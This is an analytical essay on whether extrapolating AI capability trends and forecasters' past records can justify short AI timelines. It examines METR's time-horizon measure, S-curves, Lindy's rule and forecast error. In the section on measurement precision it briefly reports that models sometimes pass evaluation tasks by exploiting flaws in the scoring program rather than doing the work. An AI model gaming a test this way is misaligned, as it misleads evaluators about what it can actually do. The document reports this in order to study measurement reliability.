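# Whether trend extrapolation and past forecasting records can justify short AI timelines

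## The two arguments and what they are meant to prove

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, and in late 2026 well-informed people's timelines differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, all expect an AI that can take over AI research from the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of a standing panel, the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Futures group moved its dates earlier mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems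 can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR judged progress at the AI company Anthropic to be very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Later that month, its rival OpenAI, which had richer data, reported only a small increase at its own laboratory.

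People who expect transformative AI within a few years tend to rely on two arguments. The first is that measured capabilities have improved steadily and will continue to do so. The second is that the people who forecast this have been right so far. Much of the disagreement over these arguments comes from people stating them loosely, without making clear which event they are dating, which premises they rely on most, or how strong a conclusion they are drawing.

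### What a date refers to

A timeline is best given as a probability distribution over arrival years. A single year in a headline can stand for several different points on that distribution. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario, *AI 2027*, after the year they thought most likely, while their medians, the dates by which they gave arrival a 50% chance, fell somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because, if arrival might come soon but might also take decades, the most likely year comes before the median.

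The panel gave even odds of AGI by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (medians across experts do not multiply exactly), so without the assumption the panel's even-odds date is somewhat after 2050. Again assuming arrival before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. A timeline is short if it gives at least a 50% chance that AGI arrives within about five years of the forecast. By that definition, the AI Futures forecast is short and the panel's is not.

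The milestones differ as well. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters make this measurable by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that was mostly drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. *AGI* is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, but each forecaster defines the details differently. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The forecasting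 site Metaculus uses a four-part test that includes robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, faults that test as too strict because it requires robotic skill, and too lax because it doesn't require the ability to carry through long projects or reach new scientific insights.

The term *superhuman AI researcher* is narrower. The AI Futures Project defines it roughly as AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could still be bad at other work, such as law. The forecasters care about this milestone because they expect it to lead quickly to broader abilities through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI research and the resulting better AI improves it further.

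The choice of milestone strongly affected the forecasts in a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, 1,580 published AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every *occupation* to be possible, the even-odds date was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to explain. 80,000 Hours guessed that respondents to the survey's previous round might have pictured people keeping a few jobs that machines could do better, such as the priesthood, or might not have thought the questions through. The gap is not a fluke of one sample, because that earlier round also had one, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

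Forecasts may therefore differ partly because people are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the year a capability first exists, the year companies use it widely, and the year its effects appear in productivity or employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, though software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

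However, the two groups also disagree about when AI will reach a given level of skill, so definitions alone don't explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which requires more skill than the panel's AGI. Their estimates of the chance that this happens before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The panel's question adds a price ceiling, requires a product on sale, and resolves only when most panellists agree that AGI exists. Those conditions might account for a few years of delay, but hardly for twenty.

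### How to read the measures

Arguments about timelines rely on charts, most of which use a *logarithmic scale*. On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal additions (1, 2, 3, 4), while on a logarithmic scale they represent multiplication by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic chart and an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary one. The straight line can make later increases look smaller than they are, because an increase from one minute to two takes up the same distance on the axis as an increase from one month to two.

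*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and small differences in it compound. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and about 35-fold in three, while one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three.

METR's *time horizon* is the measure that appears most often in these debates. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The model may finish such tasks much faster than a human would. The figure describes a particular collection of software tasks, so it does not show that the model could replace an employee for any three hours of the day. A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon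 because it allows more failures.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates statistically from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to distinguish strong models, but a combined score allows comparison between models that are years apart. ECI points don't correspond to a natural unit such as minutes, so the index is useful mainly for comparing models and measuring how fast the best score rises. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. When Epoch AI examined whether progress had recently sped up, it used the ECI unchanged but took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to a constant doubling time in the horizon.

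### The argument from continued improvement

Written out, the argument has three premises.

1. A measure of AI capability has grown at a known rate.
2. The measure will go on growing that way for long enough.
3. A stated level of the measure is enough for transformative AI.

Therefore transformative AI arrives by the date on which the measure reaches that level.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a worked example for a nearer milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead extrapolated METR's time horizon, which they called the best single piece of evidence on the question despite its flaws, using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the level required was an 80% time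 horizon of one year, which he had just cut from three years because a new model had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months, without any new data point on the trend line.

The argument therefore depends on premise 3 more than a chart suggests, and people who use the premise admit that it has little support. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They turned to other measures, namely company revenue and, their favourite, how much AI speeds up software engineering. Even a sound finishing level for coding would be several steps short of transformative AI. Coding is only part of AI research, AI research is only part of cognitive work, and transformative AI by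 definition includes effects on the economy or on science that follow only once people use the systems.

A forecaster can hold Premise 2 simply because the trend line has been straight for years, or can name the causes of the growth and argue that they will last. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a forecast of the second kind, which Todd published in March 2025. He named four drivers (initial training on large amounts of data, further training by trial and reward, more computation used on each question, and software that lets models carry out tasks of many steps) and argued that all four would keep working through 2028. A forecast based on causes is harder to make, but it also indicates what would break the trend.

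In November, Lifland and colleagues applied the argument to several measures. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research is automated gave a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report for themselves gave mid-2028, with the warning that such reports may be too optimistic. A straight-line projection of "research taste", roughly the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, gave July or September 2027. The dates are close together, which offers some reassurance to anyone who distrusts a forecast based on a single measure. But each measure needs its own threshold for a superhuman AI researcher, and the same forecasters chose all the thresholds.

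### The argument from track record

The second argument is about forecasters, and someone with no opinion on the charts can still use it.

1. Certain people or methods have predicted AI progress well.
2. Their success reflects an understanding that carries over to the next claim.
3. They now predict transformative AI soon.

So it is reasonable to expect transformative AI soon.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is a clear example of the argument from past forecasting records. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander writes in the post that "He got it all right", then concedes several misses. For instance, American controls on chip exports to China came in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had expected them in mid-2024. Alexander then introduces Kokotajlo's new scenario, which he co-wrote, so he is vouching for a colleague. Todd makes a broader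 case by scoring forecasts against the 18 months before October 2026. He finds that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

Premise 2 is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. 80,000 Hours points out that the expert forecasters in its review earned their reputations by predicting near-term current events, and that this skill may not extend to distant and radically new ones. Likewise, someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may not be accurate about the automation of research. Sceptics who correctly called a past wave of AI enthusiasm overblown also need a reason to think that the judgement behind that call applies to present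 systems.

The two arguments are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo and colleagues list both trend extrapolations and earlier forecasting successes among the things that informed *AI 2027*. If a forecaster's past successes came from extrapolating trends, they are evidence that extrapolation has worked, and so support premise 2 of the argument from continued improvement. Treating them as a separate reason for a short timeline would count them twice. The forecasting record adds separate support only to the extent that it shows judgement beyond extrapolation, such as judgement about which trends to trust or when one would change.

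### Three strengths of conclusion

Someone who says that these arguments "justify" short timelines may mean any of three things. The weakest is that nobody can reasonably dismiss the possibility of early arrival. 80,000 Hours claims only this much. It compared five groups of forecasters and concluded that their forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI in the near future. This claim is modest, but it can be enough to act on. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode, which it would not be sensible to board even if the other 70% disagreed.

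A stronger claim, which defines a short timeline, is that early arrival is more likely than not. Lifland and colleagues go further by making this claim about a single year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in that year a negligible chance. He would be surprised, however, if nothing close to such a researcher had appeared by the end of 2028, absent a slowdown. His answer to whether early arrival is more likely than not therefore changes when the window is extended by a year.

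The strongest claim is that early arrival is nearly certain. Headlines tend to come closer to this claim than forecasts do. The full title of the AI Futures update places the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", but the text discusses what is likely and gives some probabilities above 50% and others below.

A stronger conclusion needs more probable premises. In the argument from continued improvement, premise 1 can be granted because it only records measurements. The conclusion is then at least as probable as premises 2 and 3 together, and may be more probable, since transformative AI might still come by another route if one of them failed. Suppose the growth is as likely to continue as the finishing level is to be right, given that the growth continues. Each premise then needs a probability of about 32% to secure a 10% chance of early arrival, about 71% for an even chance, and about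 97.5% for a 95% chance. An unexplained straight line and a rough guess at the finishing level might justify 32% for each premise, but nobody could justify 97.5% without knowing why the line is straight and what the finishing level enables.

The argument from track record allows no such calculation, but it too needs more support for stronger conclusions. Early arrival is a real possibility if forecasters with a respectable record take it seriously. For it to be more likely than not, their accuracy on small questions must carry over to a very large one, and their judgement must outweigh that of comparably skilled people who give later dates. Near certainty would require evidence that such forecasters are almost never wrong about events of this size, and no AI forecaster has yet been tested on one.

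## When a past trend supports a forecast

The argument from continued improvement depends on a measure continuing to grow as it has so far. David Hume explained in the eighteenth century why past regularity cannot guarantee this. Bread has always nourished people, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's bread will not, so logic alone does not show that it will. Experience does not show this either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past since it always has already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

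Hume's problem applies to every forecast, including the forecast that a trend will stop, so it favours neither side in a dispute about timelines. A puzzle in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) bears more directly on trend lines. Goodman calls an object "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Changing the date or the second colour gives more such words, so the same evidence fits endless rival patterns.

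Curves have the same problem, because any set of past measurements lies on endlessly many of them. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using S-curves, or sigmoids, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off at a ceiling. A quantity grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and then a braking effect sets in. Versions with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the quantity reaches 0.5, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate measurements taken before that point could not show which version was the true one. This example is more realistic than grue, because many real processes grow freely until they come near a limit.

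A forecaster who extends a trend line adds an assumption to the data, usually a preference for simple curves. Simplicity is a weak guide here because exponentials and S-curves are both simple. Goodman's answer was that people are entitled to project descriptions with a long history of use in prediction, which "green" has and "grue" does not. Trend lines allow a more demanding test: how well curves of the same type have forecast other cases. This test doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, since it assumes that the other cases are a guide to the new one, but it lets forecasters choose a curve based on its type's forecasting record rather than on a preference alone.

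### The record of technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compiled 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They tested six proposed laws of falling cost by *hindcasting*. For each past year, they fitted each law to only the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

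Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Of the laws compared, Wright's produced the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, the method forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

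Nagy and colleagues tested a law that combined Moore's law and Wright's law. It fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit random variation in the data. A close fit to past data is therefore poor evidence that a curve will forecast well, and a forecaster who reports only the fit has left out the test that matters, which is how well the curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to.

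Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially, and under that condition the two laws make the same predictions. Their predictions differ only when production growth changes. If it slowed, Wright's law would predict slower cost declines and Moore's would not. The database had too few such cases to decide between the laws. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. So a trend can look like a function of time for decades when it depends on an input that happens to grow steadily. This matters for AI because spending and computing power have grown along with capabilities.

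In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how large the errors of a simple trend forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo earlier shocks. They made 6,391 hindcasts across 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and fitting the trend to only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the number of years ahead at close to the rate they had predicted from this model. Progress was slightly slower than forecast over long periods, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily have been chance.

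These results support extrapolation. The 53 technologies include some whose trends changed course, and the measured errors reflect those changes. However, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, such as nuclear electricity and crude oil. They applied this filter to each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts then predicted. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled or reversed was therefore less likely to stay in the sample. They found that rates of progress are fairly stable among technologies that went on to improve overall, but a forecaster does not know in advance whether a technology belongs to this group. Both studies also measured cost per unit, so applying their results to AI benchmark scores requires a further assumption.

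### How errors grow with distance

The simplest form of Farmer and Lafond's error formula applies to a quantity that changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are independent and have variance s², so s is the typical size of a shock. A forecaster estimates the constant by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends the trend t years ahead.

The forecast can miss because new shocks arrive. Over t years the variances of t independent shocks add up to s²t. It can also miss because the estimated slope is wrong. An average of m changes has variance s²/m, and extending the line for t years multiplies the slope error by t, which multiplies its variance by t². The past shocks that distorted the slope are independent of the future ones, so the two parts add:

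expected squared error = s²t + s²t²/m = s²(t + t²/m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that yearly shocks have a typical size of 0.8 doublings and the forecaster has six yearly changes to work with. One year ahead, the expected squared error is 0.64 × (1 + 1/6), or about 0.75, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.9 doublings. Four years ahead, the squared error is 0.64 × (4 + 16/6), or about 4.3, so the typical error is about 2.1 doublings, a factor of about four in either direction. Error in the estimated slope contributes more than new shocks once the number of years ahead, t, exceeds the number of yearly changes observed, m. Squared error therefore grows fastest when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

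Real errors are larger for two reasons. The forecaster has to estimate s from the same few data points, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), or 5/3 when m is six. Shocks also tend to persist, so good years often follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond ignored this, their formula predicted squared errors about half as large as those they observed. With both corrections, the four-year error in the example rises to roughly three and a half doublings, a factor of about eleven.

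An error that large in the quantity can still be a modest error in the date. If the quantity doubles three times a year, an error of three and a half doublings moves the date by a little over a year. This helps explain why people who extrapolate fast trends arrive at narrow ranges of dates. But the derivation assumed that the average yearly step stays the same, so the formula measures only the noise within an unchanged process, not the chance that the process will change.

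### Trends that stopped and bends that never came

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of a trend that ended. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers and then jets, with each taking over as the previous one reached its limits. It stopped rising after the American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976. Faster aircraft were conceivable, but no government or company wanted one enough to pay for it. Someone looking only at the chart in 1975 would have seen decades of successful transitions between technologies and no sign that they were about to stop.

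The post mainly criticizes the opposite mistake, which is predicting that a trend will soon slow when it in fact continues. The International Energy Agency's outlooks for solar power repeatedly predicted that yearly growth would level off, but it kept rising. The United Nations made a similar mistake with countries whose birth rates were falling. Each new projection showed the decline slowing from about the date of the projection, but the decline continued. Astral Codex Ten ranks an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's time horizons early in 2026 first among errors of this kind.

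Forecasters have been making the same error about oil for longer. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others have announced an imminent world peak ever since, but Sandberg and colleagues noted in 2021 that production had kept rising. They also describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, the true count had already passed ten times that number. In all these cases the forecasters were right that growth had to end at some point, but they overestimated their ability to predict when.

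One statistical reason the bend so often seems close is that early data determine the growth rate well but contain almost no information about the ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, measured this effect by fitting curves to the early parts of simulated S-curves with known ceilings. When only the first 5% of the rise was visible, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and the fitted curve put the bend about seven years ahead when it was really ten. The bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the rise had happened. The fits predicted a slowdown too early even under favourable conditions, since the data really did follow an S-curve and the fitting method suited the noise in them.

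S-curve forecasts are more accurate when they draw on data from other technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves had very similar shapes. Forecasts based on that common shape were typically within a factor of two of a technology's later use, even when made after only 5% of the rise. The paper's forecast for solar power is still wide, with a 90% range for 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of sixteen.

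The regularity may also depend on what one counts. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that diffusion no longer looks like a standard S-curve once the data include how intensively people use a technology, as well as how many have adopted it. A database of mature technologies includes only those whose growth has already levelled off. A forecaster who uses it to predict a young technology's growth therefore has to assume that the technology will follow the same path on a similar timescale.

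### Lindy's rule

A forecaster who knows only how long a process has lasted can use *Lindy's rule*, which is to expect the process to last about as long again. Astral Codex Ten proposes it as the default for AI trends and illustrates it with geysers. If a visitor learns that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would mean that the visitor had arrived at the very end of the cycle, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

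If an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a process, the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process that is now a years old will last more than x further years only if its total life exceeds a + x, which means that the fraction already over is less than a/(a + x). Under this assumption, the probability of that is a/(a + x).

Setting x equal to a gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves too much probability on very long lives, so the rule applies only to the median. The chance that a trend lasts at least another three times its present age is a quarter. A seven-year-old trend has a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. Astral Codex Ten gives this figure for AI, dating the current era from 2019.

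That figure depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began with the revival of neural networks in 2012, it is fourteen years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If a new, faster trend began in 2024, it is two years old and the chance is 50%. The airspeed record is similarly ambiguous, since by 1976 it had been rising for about seventy years counting from the first official records, or about thirty counting from the first jets. Depending on the starting date, the rule gave even odds of the rise lasting another seventy years or another thirty, but the record stopped rising at once. One such case does not refute a rule that allows for early endings, but the rule provides no way to choose the starting date.

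The assumption that the trend is observed at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to study a trend when it has become dramatic, and that may happen at a typical stage of the trend. The rule also applies only if the user knows nothing else relevant, which is rarely true. For example, nobody expects a ninety-year-old woman to live to 180, because everyone knows how long other people live.

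Those other people are a *reference class*, a set of similar cases whose outcomes guide a forecast about a new one. Reference classes add information beyond age alone, but the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar. Solar panels and nuclear power stations both arrived in the 1950s as new ways of generating electricity. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could reasonably have put both in one class. Today's AI might belong with computer hardware, whose costs fell exponentially for decades, or with aircraft, whose speeds stopped rising. Choosing between them requires a view about what drives the improvement.

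Astral Codex Ten concludes that anyone who denies that AI will reach some alarming level must either present a model of the process or accept Lindy's rule. This is a fair demand to make of sceptics who say only that all exponentials end, but it also applies to people who rely on the trend continuing to a particular date. Under Lindy's rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 58% chance of lasting five more years, far short of the near certainty that some of them express.

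### What knowing the cause adds

Knowing what drives a trend can help forecasters predict a slowdown before it appears in the data. Suppose that each person infected in an epidemic would infect 2.5 others if no one were immune. Once only 40% of people can still catch the disease, each infected person infects one other on average (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), and the number of people currently infected stops growing. In a town of 100,000, that happens after about 60,000 people have caught it. An epidemiologist can calculate this after 500 cases, when the curve still looks exponential, and can also tell that cases could double several more times before then.

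The early case counts alone could not have shown where the curve would turn down. For example, one disease might spread from each person to two others over five days, and another to three others over ten days. In the standard model, both grow by about 20% a day at first, so their early curves are identical. But the first turns down when half the population has been infected, and the second when two-thirds has. To tell them apart, forecasters need to know how long patients stay infectious, and to predict the number of cases at the turn, they also need to know the town's population. They have to get both facts from somewhere other than the curve. This is the practical answer to Goodman's puzzle about rival patterns: when past measurements fit several curves, forecasters can use evidence about the cause to choose between them.

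The slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve leaves out what causes growth to level off. Modis (2007) points out that a good fit does not establish S-shaped growth, which requires something that can multiply and a niche of limited size. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Curves In Sociotechnical Transitions*, likewise treats S-curves as empirical regularities and warns against mistaking them for causes or universal laws. Anyone who predicts a levelling-off therefore needs to say what is running out and how much of it remains, while anyone who predicts continued growth needs to show that enough remains.

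A forecast based on causes can still fail if it omits one. Crozier notes in *Forecasting s-curves is hard* that an epidemic can level off because people become immune or because the infected are isolated. The curve bends early when people stay at home and can start to climb again once they go out. Sandberg and colleagues attribute some failed COVID-19 forecasts to government failures and to second and third waves that the models did not include. Still, a forecaster who tracks the causes can revise the forecast when people change their behaviour, before case counts change.

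An engineer studying the airspeed record could have calculated the limit of the existing engines, and an economist could have seen that nobody had a reason to pay for better ones. AI forecasters have only part of the equivalent knowledge. Astral Codex Ten observes that they understand what data centres cost and how companies build them, but are unsure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, and do not know why performance improves so regularly with scale. They can project data centre costs and construction some years ahead from known causes. For training data and the effects of scale, they have to extrapolate from past trends, which produces wide errors and depends on which trends one counts as similar.

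## What the measures of AI capability measure

The argument from continued improvement begins with a measure that has grown at a known rate. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are statistical estimates, and errors in them affect a forecast in different ways. An error in *level* puts a model too high or too low on the chart. If every model is off by the same factor, the trend line keeps its slope but reaches any given value somewhat earlier or later. An error in *slope* misstates how fast models improve, and it shifts the predicted date more in longer-range forecasts. Readers can also misunderstand the *meaning* of accurate numbers. A forecaster might then correctly predict when the measure will reach some value without learning when AI will do the work that the value seems to describe.

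### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. The rationale was that a task's length should be a good guide to its difficulty, because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step. Version 1.1 of the method uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

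METR times skilled professionals on these tasks, usually over about four attempts per task. It leaves out failed attempts and combines the successful times with a geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. METR uses this average as the task's length. It then runs an AI model on each task several times without human help and records whether it succeeds each time.

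The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

METR fits the equation ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t to a model's record, where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human t minutes. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the log odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals α/β. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals (α − 1.39)/β.

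A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes (log₂ t = 6) and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes (log₂ t ≈ 4). On a 256-minute task, its log odds of success are 4.2 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4, or about a 20% chance.

The gap between the two horizons is similar for real models. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 therefore looks like a system for two-hour tasks or for half-hour tasks depending on how much failure the user can tolerate. The 80% horizon is also not an independent measurement, as one of the method's main creators explained in a note on its limits that METR published nine months after the original paper. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a model begins to solve some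 very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which implies more failures on short tasks. The model's 80% horizon can then fall even though the model has improved.

Some work requires far better than 80% reliability. The formula would produce a 99% horizon for any model, but according to the METR note, the present tasks can't support such an estimate. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

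### Precision at the top of the chart

METR can give only wide ranges for the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the limitations note leaves open whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

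The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it cannot, and the best models now solve some of the hardest. *How to game the METR plot* shows that if β is the same for every model, the horizon depends only on the share of tasks a model solves, whichever they are, and on the lengths of the tasks in the set. The post used a constant β of 0.7 and recovered METR's straight trend line from overall success rates alone.

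Suppose a set contains equal numbers of tasks lasting 16, 64 and 256 minutes, and β is 0.7. A model that solves 50% of them has a horizon of 64 minutes. To double that horizon, a model must solve 63%. Further doublings require 75%, 84%, 91% and 95%. The first doubling requires 13 more percentage points and the last only four, so when a model already solves most of the tasks, solving a few more can double its estimated horizon. At 95%, the estimate is 34 hours, although the longest task in the set lasts just over four.

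Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR has to decide how to count such attempts. Its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted them. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings, none of which is due to sampling error.

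These problems affect the level of the newest models and the slope over the last few months, but have little effect on the slope over several years. In Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is about ten and a half doublings, with a range of nine to thirteen across the interval for Opus. From GPT-5, at about three hours, to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled twice. Even if the GPT-5 figure is exact, the interval for Opus allows anything from less than one doubling to more than four. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since the same tasks produce similar errors for each. Even so, Lee was right to say that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

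### Errors in the human times

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR could not obtain valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. The measured lengths depend on whom METR timed and how it treated the results. Timing top engineers, who would finish faster than the professionals METR timed, would give shorter lengths. Counting a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours would give longer ones. According to the METR note, using the ordinary mean would have raised the averages by about 25%.

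ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through to the final results. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The source is a pseudonymous forum post with code written almost entirely by an AI, so it carries less weight than a reviewed paper. Still, the small change in doubling time is mathematically expected, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the trend line up by 1.2 doublings on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, that shifts a forecast date by about five months.

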